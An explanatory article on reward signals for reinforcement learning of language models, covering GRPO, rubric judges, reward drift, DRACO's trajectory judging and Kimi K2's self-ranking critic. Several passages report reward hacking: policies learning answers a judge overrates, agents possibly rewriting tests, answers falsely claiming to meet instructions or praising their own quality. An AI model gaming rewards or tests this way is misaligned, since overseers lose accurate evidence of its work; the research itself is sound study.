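# Self-critique rubric rewards, checkable outcomes and reward drift

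## Checked rewards, judged rewards and what drift means

In reinforcement learning, a language model, called the policy, writes answers to prompts. Each answer receives a numerical score, called the reward, and an optimizer changes the model's weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. The score can come from a program that compares the answer with a known result, or from a language model, sometimes the policy itself, that judges the answer against a written list of criteria called a rubric. Either way, training pushes the policy toward whatever raises the score, even when it doesn't improve the answer.

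### One training step

A widely used version of the training step is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. For each prompt the policy produces a group of answers; each sampled answer is a rollout. A scorer gives every rollout a reward. The optimizer subtracts the group's average reward from each one and divides by the group's standard deviation:

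advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training raises the probability of each token in a rollout with a positive advantage and lowers it in one with a negative advantage. A cap limits how much any single update can count, and a penalty discourages the model from moving far from a reference copy. In the original run, the group had 64 answers, and a learned reward model scored them.

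Suppose a group has four rollouts and only one is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

Only differences within the group matter, so a scorer that adds 0.2 to every score changes nothing. But dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of those differences. If an AI judge gives four stories 0.82, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.80, the advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58, so a slight preference affects the policy as strongly as the difference between one right answer and three wrong ones. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, which barely changes this. If all four scores are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the scores on that prompt.

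### A maths problem and a short story

Suppose a model is asked for the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48. The answer is 144, and a program can check whether a rollout ends with that number. This is a checkable outcome, and papers usually call the resulting score a "verifiable reward". For coding tasks, the check is a set of tests that the model's code must pass.

Such a check is reliable but narrow. Persuasive prose will not make a program accept 150 when the correct answer is 144. But Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that the check rewards the final answer and ignores the steps, so a policy can get full marks for a guess with invented reasoning attached. A policy that works with files and tools may also find a way to rewrite the tests.

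Suppose the request is instead for a thousand-word story about two sisters selling their father's house. A program can count the words but can check little else. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models to write video scripts, describes three difficulties with such tasks: overall quality can't be checked automatically, several requirements have to be met at once, and many quite different answers are valid. The developer therefore supplies a rubric, which might include distinct voices for the sisters, an ending that follows from earlier events, and about the right length. A judge, meaning an AI model whose verdict becomes the reward, scores each story. The judge for a story is normally reference-free, which means it sees the request and the answer but has no correct answer to compare with.

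Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, note that a checkable reward is formally a special case of a rubric, with one criterion, a weight of one, and an exact match deciding whether the answer meets it. This equivalence explains why the same optimizer works with both, but it doesn't cover how each criterion is judged. Whether an answer ends in 144 can be checked from the text alone, while in training, whether a story's ending follows from earlier events is decided by a neural network whose input includes the policy's own wording.

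Labs still want judged rewards because many tasks have no checkable outcome. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lists creative writing, open-ended questions and complex agent work as tasks with several acceptable results and no deterministic check. People could grade these, but grading gets more expensive as answers grow longer and agents take more steps, and on tasks that are hard even for experts, the graders need help themselves. The older substitute, a reward model trained on pairs of answers that people have compared, needs many comparisons and tends to rely on length and formatting, as Gunjal and colleagues observe. A rubric at least lets a developer see which criterion an answer failed and change that criterion. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) names Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3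 and DeepSeek-V4 among production systems with rubric-like criteria in their training or data pipelines, although developers often document the practice only in part.

### How AI models came to supply the score

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard earlier method, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy is trained against that model. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic replaced all the human labels for harmlessness with a language model's judgments. They wrote around ten principles in plain language and asked the model which of two answers to a harmful request better followed a given principle. They then trained a preference model on these comparisons and on human comparisons about helpfulness, and used it to supply the reward. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant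 to earlier ones trained with human harmlessness labels.

The judge in that design was a separate model with fixed weights. In 2024, Yuan and colleagues proposed self-rewarding language models, in which one model both writes and judges the answers. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model writes several answers to a question, scores them, uses the scores to form pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and trains on those pairs. The updated model then writes and judges the answers in the next round.

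*Rubrics as Rewards* brought prompt-specific checklists into GRPO training in 2025. For each medical or scientific question, a strong model used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria, and a smaller model judged the rollouts against them. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, from the same year, judged its own answers, and Moonshot kept retraining it as a judge on tasks with checkable results.

### What happens when a policy trains hard against a proxy

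*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic measurement of how far a policy can be optimized against an imperfect reward model before its work gets worse. Human grades were too expensive at the scale needed, so the experimenters replaced the human graders with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and called its score "gold". They used this model to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimized against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

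The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score continued to climb. Let *d* be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one, a standard measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved. For best-of-*n* sampling, which draws *n* answers and keeps the one the proxy likes most, the gold score fitted

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

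This is a parabola, with the gain peaking at *d* = α/2β and falling to zero at *d* = α/β. For reinforcement learning the fit was *d*(α − β log *d*), which also rises and then falls. Larger proxies and more comparison data gave better gold scores. A larger policy gained less from the optimization but did not over-optimize noticeably more.

If the proxy were the gold score plus well-behaved random noise, harder optimization would waste effort on the noise, but the gold score would keep rising, though more slowly. Because the gold score fell instead, Gao and colleagues concluded that either the noise was not well-behaved or some other mechanism was at work. One possibility is that the proxy consistently overrates a region of unusual answers, which the policy reaches only after enough training.

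In a recent follow-up, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) also studied the role of data, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the divergence allowed or the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, whichever is smaller. Doubling the divergence that the data can support therefore requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons.

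In both studies, "true quality" is the score from a larger reward model, so neither curve directly shows what human readers would have thought. Both also kept the proxy fixed while the policy optimized against it, which is the simplest of the situations people now call drift.

### Three things that go by the name of drift

Reward drift is a gap between the judge's score and independently measured quality that grows during training. A judge that scores everything ten points too high throughout training is biased, but it has not drifted. Detecting drift requires an independent measure of quality because the reward can rise whether or not the work is improving. One cause of drift is reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score by exploiting flaws in the scoring method.

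**The policy finds answers that a fixed judge overrates**, even though the judge's weights and the rubric haven't changed. In the story example, the policy might learn to end every story with a paragraph explaining the theme because that earns high marks for coherence. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports an experiment with checkable maths answers in which a frozen judge accepted 65% of wrong answers before one round of training and 89% after it. Something similar happens with rubrics and open-ended answers. *MetaRubric* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The training reward rose, while a panel of stronger judges found that the answers satisfied less of the rubric. Some of the reward was for content that the answers didn't include.

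A frozen judge can avoid this failure. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrated a judge on answers from four other models, froze it, and checked it against an answer key on 25,600 samples from a policy in training. Its average calibration error, the gap between its stated confidence and the actual rate of correct answers, was 0.074, about half that of a more conventional judge built on the same model. Because the questions had an answer key, the result is weak evidence of how well a frozen judge would score stories.

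**The judge's standards shift because training changes its weights.** An identical story might score 0.6 early in the run and 0.8 later. This can happen whenever the judge learns during the run, and it is hard to avoid when policy and judge share one set of weights. Zhu and colleagues tested the effect by comparing a changing judge with a frozen one. They deliberately flipped some of a self-judging model's verdicts on a safety task, so that its labels agreed with those of an outside evaluator, GPT-5, 72.1% of the time. After an identical first update, one run continued with the changing model as judge and the other used a frozen judge. By the third round, quality had fallen a further 12.8 points with the changing judge and 0.1 with the frozen one. When the starting labels agreed with GPT-5 only 17% of the time, the further losses were 48.8 and 6.0 points. Without any flipped verdicts, the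 self-judging model improved from 89.9% to 92.2%. Sharing weights seems to amplify errors already in the labels, but in this setting the model's ordinary errors were not enough to cause a decline.

Freezing the judge can also hurt performance. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) trained agents with a critic, a model that comments on their attempts, and found that freezing the critic lowered final performance in every environment tested. On a simulated shopping site, the frozen critic did well early but fell behind later, as the agent's remaining mistakes became subtler. A judge that changes during training may therefore be better than a frozen one. Shan and Shao propose measuring such changes by having the current judge rescore a fixed set of old answers and correlating the new scores with the original ones. They have not tested the idea, and a low correlation would show only that the judge had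 changed, so finding out whether it had improved or got worse would still require an outside standard.

**Rubric scores no longer distinguish between answers, because all of them satisfy the rubric.** Every story in the group now has distinct voices, a prepared ending and the right length, so every story scores 1.0. Tian and colleagues call a criterion saturated when all the sampled answers receive full credit on it. A saturated criterion adds the same constant to each reward, so subtracting the group average cancels it. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that 24.5% of 32,653 groups of eight answers had identical scores, and in 95.5% of those every answer scored at least 0.8. The share of groups with identical scores did not grow during that run, in which the rubric generator was also learning, but the average spread of scores within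 groups shrank from 0.073 to 0.064. GRPO divides by that spread, so it scales any remaining differences, including judge noise, up to full size. A nearly saturated group may therefore be worse than a fully saturated one.

Saturation loosely fits the definition of drift. The judge may be right about every criterion, but the reward no longer carries any information about qualities the rubric never mentioned. Checkable rewards saturate too. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) shows the learning signal vanishing as a policy approaches 100% on a maths problem. But a policy that always gets 144 has nothing more to learn from the rectangle problem, whereas eight stories that all pass the rubric can still differ a good deal in how well they read. When Tian and colleagues replaced saturated criteria with checks for flaws visible in the current scripts,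 scores on a separate, fixed set of metrics were 3.82 points higher than with an unchanging rubric.

### Two questions about grounding

Grounding means tying the judge's score, or the judge's training, to checkable outcomes. A developer can combine the judge's score with the result of a program that checks the same answer, or train the judge on problems with known solutions in the hope that its judgment improves in general. Neither method adds new criteria to a saturated rubric, so the main reason to use grounding is to address the other two problems, overrated answers and moving standards.

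An experimenter can settle whether grounding prevents drift on checkable tasks in a given setup by hiding an answer key from the judge and comparing the judge's scores with it throughout training. It is harder to tell whether the benefit carries over to tasks that have no answer key. A judge that has learned to catch false arithmetic has practiced checking claims rather than accepting them, which might help it judge the story about the sisters, but the skill might also be specific to arithmetic. Finding out requires human readers or a stronger AI judge as the outside standard, and a stronger judge can share the weaker one's blind spots.

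## How a written rubric becomes a reward

GRPO needs a single number for each answer, but a rubric is a list of separate requirements. Someone writes the requirements, a judge decides which of them an answer meets, and a formula combines those decisions into that number.

### Who writes the criteria

Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, but having them do so for every prompt in a training set is expensive. Gunjal and colleagues used language models instead, with GPT-4o writing criteria for about 20,000 medical questions and o3-mini for a similar number of scientific ones. Each model worked from a reference answer and sorted its criteria into four categories. Essential criteria cover facts or safety checks without which an answer is invalid, important ones cover key reasoning, optional ones cover useful extras, and pitfalls describe common mistakes. The first three categories carry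 weights from 5 down to 1, and pitfalls carry −1 or −2. The models wrote an average of 7.5 criteria per question.

One of the medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg man whose blood has become dangerously acidic. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but correcting too fast is risky, so the reference answer recommends starting with about 150. One of the two criteria with the top weight of 5 is that the answer recommends about 150 mEq over four hours. The judge never sees the reference answer, but the criterion contains the correct dose, so grading with a rubric like this isn't really reference-free. No criterion for the story about the two sisters could contain the answer in this way.

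Pitfall criteria are easy to score backwards because their wording is inconsistent. The one in the bicarbonate rubric says the answer "does not mention" the risks of overcorrection, which is true of a bad answer, while the one in the paper's science example says the answer "must not" make a certain assumption, which is true of a good one. Both have a weight of −1, so a program that deducts marks whenever a negatively weighted criterion is met would score the second one backwards. When Gunjal and colleagues trained with a weighted sum, they treated pitfalls as positively worded and gave them a weight of +0.9, which would reverse the first one instead. In a separate test, removing the pitfalls left the trained model's HealthBench score at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest this is because models are poor at anticipating likely mistakes, but the inconsistent wording may also have contributed.

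Other methods give the rubric writer a good and a bad answer and have it identify the differences. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, object that this can miss requirements that both answers meet or both break. Their own rubric writer works from the instruction alone. They then trained it further, rewarding rubrics that led a fixed judge to score the preferred answer higher. After this training, its rubrics picked the preferred answer more often but agreed less with rubrics written by experts.

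### From verdicts to one number

In the most common setup, the judge receives the prompt, an answer and a criterion, and decides whether the answer meets the criterion. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for this kind of scoring, uses a separate call for each criterion because when a judge assesses several at once, its assessment of one tends to affect the others. This requires many calls. With 16 rollouts per question and an average of 7.5 criteria, Gunjal and colleagues needed about 120 verdicts per question.

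Yes-or-no verdicts are coarse, but judges seem to be less accurate on graded scales. On 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, Rao and Callison-Burch's Gemini judge matched the reference label 87% of the time on a yes-or-no criterion about factual accuracy. On four graded criteria, it matched exactly only 38% to 58% of the time, though it was usually within one level. The set had only one yes-or-no criterion, so this is weak evidence about the two formats in general. Graded scores can also distort the weights. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge may correctly separate good responses from bad ones on two equally weighted criteria but leave a much bigger gap between their scores on one, which then has more influence on the total.

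Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for combining yes-or-no verdicts:

*R* = (sum of *w*·*g* over positive criteria + sum of |*w*|·(1 − *g*) over negative criteria) / sum of |*w*|

Here *w* is a criterion's weight, and *g* is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. An answer earns the weight of each positive criterion it meets and each pitfall it avoids. Dividing by the total weight keeps *R* between 0 and 1 however many criteria there are.

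Take a shortened bicarbonate rubric. The answer should recommend about 150 mEq over four hours (weight 5), show the calculation (3) and explain what the patient's lab values mean (2). The pitfall is recommending the full 780 mEq straight away (−2). The absolute weights add up to 12. The policy produces four answers, with a mean reward of 0.708:

| Answer | Points out of 12 | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage | Advantage after a judge error on D |
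|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right dose, calculation, explanation | 5 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 12 | 1.000 | +0.292 | +1.30 | +1.26 |
| B: right dose, calculation | 5 + 3 + 0 + 2 = 10 | 0.833 | +0.125 | +0.56 | +0.14 |
| C: right dose only | 5 + 0 + 0 + 2 = 7 | 0.583 | −0.125 | −0.56 | −1.54 |
| D: calculation, explanation, full dose at once | 0 + 3 + 2 + 0 = 5 | 0.417 | −0.292 | −1.30 | +0.14 |

Now suppose that D mentions 150 mEq in passing, as what a more cautious doctor might give, and the judge wrongly credits the weight-5 criterion. D's reward rises to 10/12 and the group mean to 0.813. Relative to the mean, D moves from −0.29 to +0.02, or from −1.30 to +0.14 after GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Training now makes D, a dangerous answer, slightly more likely. The error also gives B, a good answer, the same small push as D, and pushes C, which is brief but safe, down almost three times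 as hard as before.

Cheap judges make such errors often. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges with a panel of three stronger models, using answers from a policy they had not yet trained. On medical criteria, 10.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts gave credit that the panel's majority withheld, compared with 4.8% for the larger GPT-OSS-120B. At GPT-4o-mini's rate, the 16 verdicts in the bicarbonate example would include one or two false credits on average. *RAR^2* (2026) statistically separates stable differences between answers from the judge's inconsistency on a single answer. This can expose a judge that guesses, but not one that makes the same mistake consistently, such as crediting D with the right dose every time.

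Rao and Callison-Burch, like *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), instead subtract penalties from the points earned, divide by the positive weights alone, and clip the result to between 0 and 1. Under this formula, D scores (3 + 2 − 2)/10 = 0.3. The change usually makes no difference under GRPO, because for answers that share a rubric the two formulas differ only by a shift and a change of scale, which GRPO removes when it computes the advantage. The exception is when scores are clipped. An answer that meets none of the positive criteria scores 0 whether or not it also recommends the full dose, so the penalty stops working on the worst answers.

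### What a weighted sum loses

An answer that shows the calculation, explains the lab values and never recommends a dose earns 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 points. C, which gives only the right dose, also earns 7. Because the points are added together, an answer can make up for missing the most important criterion by meeting easier ones.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured the effect of training a policy on such a sum. After training on medical prompts, a 4-billion-parameter model's score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on a separate set of physician-written criteria, used to assess whether the answer gets the decision right for this patient, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. An AI judge scored both sets, but two judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's answers. The trained model's answers were four times as long, and one gave the advice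 to call 911 only after more than 2,000 characters. Length alone doesn't explain the fall, since cutting answers by 42% did not change the second score.

The experimenters then edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a concrete item without analyzing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. They next grouped the criteria without rewording them and counted a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. Training with these groups recovered about a third of the loss. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also gives each group a condition that voids it, such as delaying urgent care. This raised the second score to 36.8, but most of the loss remained, since the untrained model scored 54.1.

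Liu and Wang use a stricter ordering. Their formula ranks answers first by how many hard rules they satisfy, and uses softer qualities only to break ties. Good style can't make up for a broken rule, but an answer that satisfies two trivial rules still scores higher than one that satisfies only a crucial rule.

### One overall score

A developer can skip the arithmetic and ask the judge to rate the whole answer from 1 to 10. This takes one call per answer and requires no weights, but a score of 6 doesn't show what was wrong with the answer. Rao and Callison-Burch also note that such ratings tend to cluster on one value, which leaves GRPO few score differences to learn from.

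Gunjal and colleagues compared both approaches, and a mixture of the two in which the judge reads the whole rubric but gives a single score. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The mixture did best overall, ahead of the weighted sum. It beat a plain 1-to-10 rating by up to 31% (relative) on HealthBench and 7% (relative) on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. A fixed list of four generic criteria, such as being correct and concise, did worse than rubrics written for each question. Because GPT-4o-mini also graded HealthBench, some of the 31% may reflect that model's biases as a judge. The smaller GPQA gain is more trustworthy because that test has an answer key.

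Further runs, tested on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, help to show where the gain comes from:

| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Plain 1-to-10 rating | 23.9% |
| Rating with a reference answer in view | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

A rubric that a model wrote without help worked about as well as showing the judge a reference answer, and basing the rubric on the reference added another four points. The weights seem to have mattered less than the list of criteria. In another comparison, removing the category labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. The benefit also varied a good deal between judges. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, rubric training beat the plain rating by 4.7 points,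 but with a 14-billion-parameter judge from the same family, the difference was 0.1 points.

### Ranking answers against each other

Scoring answers one at a time is called pointwise judging. In pairwise judging, the judge picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the wins and losses produce a ranking. Kimi K2 ranks its own answers this way. Pairwise judging is attractive because GRPO only uses differences within a group, and pointwise scores often bunch together. *QUEST* (2026), on training research agents, describes a judge that scored each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1 and gave about half of the reports a total close to the maximum. But comparisons only help if the two answers are fairly close in quality. When the developers then had the judge compare each report with one by a stronger model, the policy lost almost every time, so the rewards collapsed towards zero.

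*RankBuffer* (2026) ranks the policy's own rollouts and spaces their rewards evenly from −1 to 1. A policy trained this way beat the best pointwise method by an average of 3.83 points across four benchmarks of open-ended answers, although the same judge was used for training and for grading the benchmarks. Comparing every pair in a group of eight answers takes 28 judgments, while pointwise scoring takes 8. *RankBuffer* instead keeps some earlier answers as fixed points on a quality scale and places each new answer relative to them. This used less than half the judging tokens of the strongest rival ranking method and performed nearly as well.

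Evenly spaced ranking scores ignore how much the answers differ. Four answers always get −1, −0.33, +0.33 and +1, whether they range from excellent to dangerous or are nearly identical. If all four are equally dangerous, a rubric gives them equal scores and the policy learns nothing, but a strict ranking still puts one first, and training reinforces it. A preference also carries less information than a set of rubric verdicts. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a program can use the verdicts on two answers to determine the winner, but can't recover the verdicts from the winner.

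Pairwise judges may also be easier to fool. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), adding irrelevant features that the judge was biased toward flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences, compared with 9% of absolute scores. The order of the two answers can also affect the verdict. This kind of weakness may have affected training in Liu and Wang's experiments. The most accurate pairwise rubric judge they tested produced a policy that claimed to follow the instructions but did worse than the untrained model on IFEval, a test of instruction following. So a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons does not reliably predict the quality of the policy it will produce.

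### Scoring an agent's trajectory

An agent that manages someone's apps may take dozens of steps and finish with a short message saying that the job is done, but that message alone is poor evidence. In *DRACO*, Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026) give the judge the whole trajectory, with the agent's code and the apps' responses in order, and require it to cite evidence for each verdict. They trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on 90 tasks from AppWorld, a simulation of nine apps. AppWorld's unit tests check whether the agent completed a task, but the researchers used them only to measure the result, not to compute the reward.

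For each task, the judge, GPT-5.4, proposes criteria from the instruction and from six sampled trajectories, then merges them into one list. When the task is to follow the artists of all the indie songs in the user's playlists, the criteria include removing duplicate artists and using only the user's own playlists. The judge then marks each trajectory as pass, fail or "not applicable" on each criterion. For example, an agent that never hit an error gets "not applicable" on error recovery, because a pass would credit it for something it didn't do. The reward leaves out any criterion that none of the six trajectories failed, and equals (passes − fails) / (passes + fails) on the rest.

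Ordinary GRPO would then apply the same advantage to every token of a trajectory, although a failed trajectory can contain mostly good steps. In DRACO the judge also names the steps responsible for each verdict. The quality *Q* of a step is the share of the criteria citing it that passed. If the trajectory's advantage *A* is positive, the step's weight *w* equals *Q*, and if *A* is negative, *w* is 1 − *Q*. Each token in step *j* then receives

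*a*ⱼ = *A* · *N* · *w*ⱼ / (*n*ⱼ · sum of all *w*)

where *n*ⱼ is the number of tokens in the step and *N* the number in all the steps together. The advantages still add up to the same total as in GRPO, but good steps get more of it in a successful trajectory and bad steps get more of it in an unsuccessful one. A step can't gain influence by being long. In one logged trajectory, the only criterion citing the first two steps passed, which gave them a weight of 1. Two of the three criteria citing steps 4 and 6 failed, so those steps had a weight of 1/3 and a third of the influence. The trajectory failed three of its five criteria overall, and training still reinforced it because the rest of the group did worse on average.

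The trained agent completed 85.3% of AppWorld's standard test tasks, up from 69.4%. Training on the unit tests with the same settings reached 80.0%, and training on random rewards reached 74.0%, so some of the improvement did not depend on a judge. A fixed rubric without step credit reached 81.1%. On a harder set with unfamiliar apps, the full method and unit-test training differed by only 1.6 points. Gandhi and colleagues did not check whether the credit went to the right steps, and the evidence for each step is thin, since half of the cited steps had only one criterion citing them.

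### How well the policy judges its own trajectories

GPT-5.4 was the most expensive part of this training, so the same paper examines whether the policy could replace it as the judge. The experimenters took the judging requests from a run that GPT-5.4 had judged and sent them to the policy as it stood one training step earlier. The policy had not rewarded itself in that run, so any faults in its judging did not come from learning to exploit its own verdicts.

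The policy agreed with GPT-5.4 on 89.4% of 60,689 verdicts. Passing every criterion would have given 72.0% agreement. The policy passed 30.4% of the criteria that GPT-5.4 failed, but failed only 1.3% of those that GPT-5.4 passed. These figures measure agreement with another model, not correctness, and come from single calls without extended reasoning.

Gandhi and colleagues regard leniency as the safer error because it narrows the gaps within a group without reordering the answers. That holds if the false passes are spread evenly across the answers. In the bicarbonate example, a single false pass narrowed the gaps and moved the worst answer to second place. DRACO's criteria all count equally, so one error does less damage there, but it can still change the order.

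The policy's grading also became more lenient during training. Of the criteria that GPT-5.4 marked as failed, the policy passed 22.1% in the first quarter of the run and 34.9% in the last. The policy may have become a worse judge as it trained. Its remaining mistakes may also have become harder to spot, since GPT-5.4 was failing fewer criteria by then. The replay doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

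The policy was worse at writing criteria than at applying them. It produced only about a fifth of the criteria that GPT-5.4 wrote for the same trajectories. Two judges can reasonably choose different checks, and GPT-5.4 reproduced only 43% of its own criteria when it wrote them for a second trajectory of the same task, but the policy's rate was half that. When merging proposals into a final list, the policy kept most of the criteria that GPT-5.4 kept and many others, averaging 15.3 per group against GPT-5.4's 6.3. Only 31.3% of the policy's merged criteria were failed by at least one trajectory, compared with 46.5% of GPT-5.4's. This difference may matter less than it seems, because DRACO discards criteria that every trajectory passes, which can't separate the answers. Multiplying the averages suggests that the policy's longer lists still contained more usable criteria, about five per group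 against three, though some may overlap and punish the same mistake twice.

In a full training run with the policy as its own judge, the experimenters turned on extended reasoning and counted a criterion as passed only if three separate calls all passed it. The agent completed 81.1% of the standard tasks, about the same as with unit tests, and judging cost $316 instead of $1,607. On unfamiliar apps, it was less reliable than the agents trained with unit tests or with GPT-5.4 as the judge. It succeeded in all three attempts on 36.9% of tasks, compared with 40.4% and 43.9% respectively.

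## Kimi K2: a model that ranks its own answers and retrains its judge

In DRACO's replayed judging requests, the policy became a more lenient judge as its training went on. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has a mechanism meant to limit this kind of drift. K2 ranks its own answers to open-ended prompts, and during the same training run Moonshot keeps updating the model's judgment with results from tasks that have checkable outcomes. Moonshot calls the model the actor when it answers and the critic when it judges. The technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), covers the whole mechanism in a few paragraphs and a one-page appendix.

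K2 has about a trillion parameters, with 32 billion active for each token. Moonshot pre-trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens of text, fine-tuned it on example answers, and then ran reinforcement learning on checkable and open-ended prompts together.

### What Moonshot counts as checkable

Most of the checkable tasks are common ones, such as maths and science questions with known answers, logic puzzles like Sudoku, programming contests, and software repairs taken from GitHub, where the model's code has to pass tests. For the maths, science and logic problems, Moonshot measured how often the fine-tuned model already solved each one and kept those of moderate difficulty, because very easy and very hard problems may teach it little.

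AI models provide some or all of the scores for other tasks in the same collection, which Moonshot calls its "Verifiable Rewards Gym". When a prompt contains complicated instructions, a program checks requirements such as length, and a language model judges the ones that need interpretation. A "hack-check layer" checks for answers that claim to have followed an instruction when they haven't. Another judge, trained for the purpose, checks for factual claims that the material given to the model doesn't support. For safety, one model writes prompts designed to get around K2's safeguards, and a judge decides whether each attempt succeeded.

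What "grounding" means in K2 depends on which prompts Moonshot uses to update the critic, and it specifies only that the rollouts come from "verifiable-reward prompts". If these are only maths and code prompts, the critic learns from results checked by a program, but if they include the whole collection, it also learns from other models' judgments, including mistaken ones.

### How the critic ranks answers

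The critic first trains during fine-tuning, on a mixture of public and in-house preference data, so it starts with the standards of whoever labelled that data. In reinforcement learning, the actor writes several answers to a general prompt, and the critic ranks them by comparing two at a time.

It makes these comparisons under three kinds of rubric. Core rubrics express the values Moonshot wants in all of K2's answers. Prescriptive rubrics are rules against reward hacking. Moonshot's data team also writes rubrics for particular kinds of instruction. The report's appendix contains the core and prescriptive ones:

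| Rubric | Kind | What it favors | What it targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity and Relevance | Core | A concise answer to the whole request, with one definite choice when the user needs one | Unnecessary detail and long lists |
| Conversational Fluency and Engagement | Core | Natural conversation, with useful observations, a suitable tone and few follow-up questions | Replies that answer the question and contribute nothing else |
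| Objective and Grounded Interaction | Core | Direct work on the request | Flattery, and remarks about the request itself, such as how unusual it is |
| Initial Praise | Prescriptive | An answer that starts without a compliment | Openings such as "Good question!" |
| Explicit Justification | Prescriptive | An answer that doesn't argue for its own quality | Passages explaining why the answer is good or how it fulfils the request |

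The two prescriptive rules address a weakness of any judge that reads the policy's own wording. If the policy adds a note to the story about the two sisters, claiming that each has a distinct voice, as requested, the critic might rank the story higher even though it is no better. The Explicit Justification rule forbids such a note, but it might not cover a closing paragraph that explains the story's theme, since Moonshot exempts text that only describes the content. Rules like these work against tricks that a developer has already noticed, but the policy can still find others.

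Moonshot wants the critic to promote helpfulness, creativity, depth of reasoning, factuality and safety. None of the five published rubrics mentions creativity, factual accuracy or safety, and the third uses "grounded" to describe tone. When two stories satisfy all five, the critic's choice between them must depend on the unpublished rubrics or its own preferences.

Those preferences have considerable influence even when a rubric applies. Moonshot can make some rubrics mandatory, but K2 "retains the flexibility to weigh them against its internal priors". K2 doesn't use a weighted sum like the one in the bicarbonate example, so nobody can tell from a ranking which requirement decided it. This flexibility could prevent the absurd results that rigid formulas sometimes produce, but it also allows an inaccurate critic to make more errors.

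### From a ranking to a change in the policy

K2 takes its basic training algorithm from an earlier Moonshot model, which *Kimi k1.5* (2025) describes. For each prompt *x*, the policy samples *K* answers, *y*₁ to *y*ₖ. Training then minimizes the average, over prompts and answers, of

[*r*(*x*, *y*ᵢ) − *r̄*(*x*) − τ log(π_new(*y*ᵢ|*x*) / π_old(*y*ᵢ|*x*))]²

Here *r* is the reward for an answer and *r̄* is the average reward in its group. The fraction compares the answer's probability under the policy being trained, π_new, with its probability under the policy that wrote it, π_old. The positive number τ controls how strongly training keeps the policy close to its previous state.

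The squared term for an answer is zero when its log ratio equals (*r* − *r̄*)/τ, which means its new probability is its old one multiplied by exp((*r* − *r̄*)/τ). In the rectangle problem, with one right answer in a group of four, the right answer has a reward 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. If τ were 0.5, the target multipliers would be about 4.5 for the right answer and 0.6 for each wrong one. If τ were 1, they would be about 2.1 and 0.8. Moonshot doesn't give the value of τ it used.

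Unlike GRPO, this objective doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so the size of a reward difference matters. For the four stories with scores of 0.82, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.80, the differences from the average are +0.015 and −0.005, one-fiftieth the size of those in the maths group.

K2's critic ranks stories instead of scoring them, and Moonshot doesn't explain how it converts a ranking into the reward *r*. One simple method would be to reward each story with the share of its comparisons that it won. Four stories would then receive 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, however similar they were. The top story would be 0.5 above average even if the critic barely preferred it, which is two-thirds of the 0.75 advantage that the only correct maths answer in a group of four would get. Whether the objective limits the influence of small, possibly mistaken preferences therefore depends on a step that Moonshot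 hasn't published.

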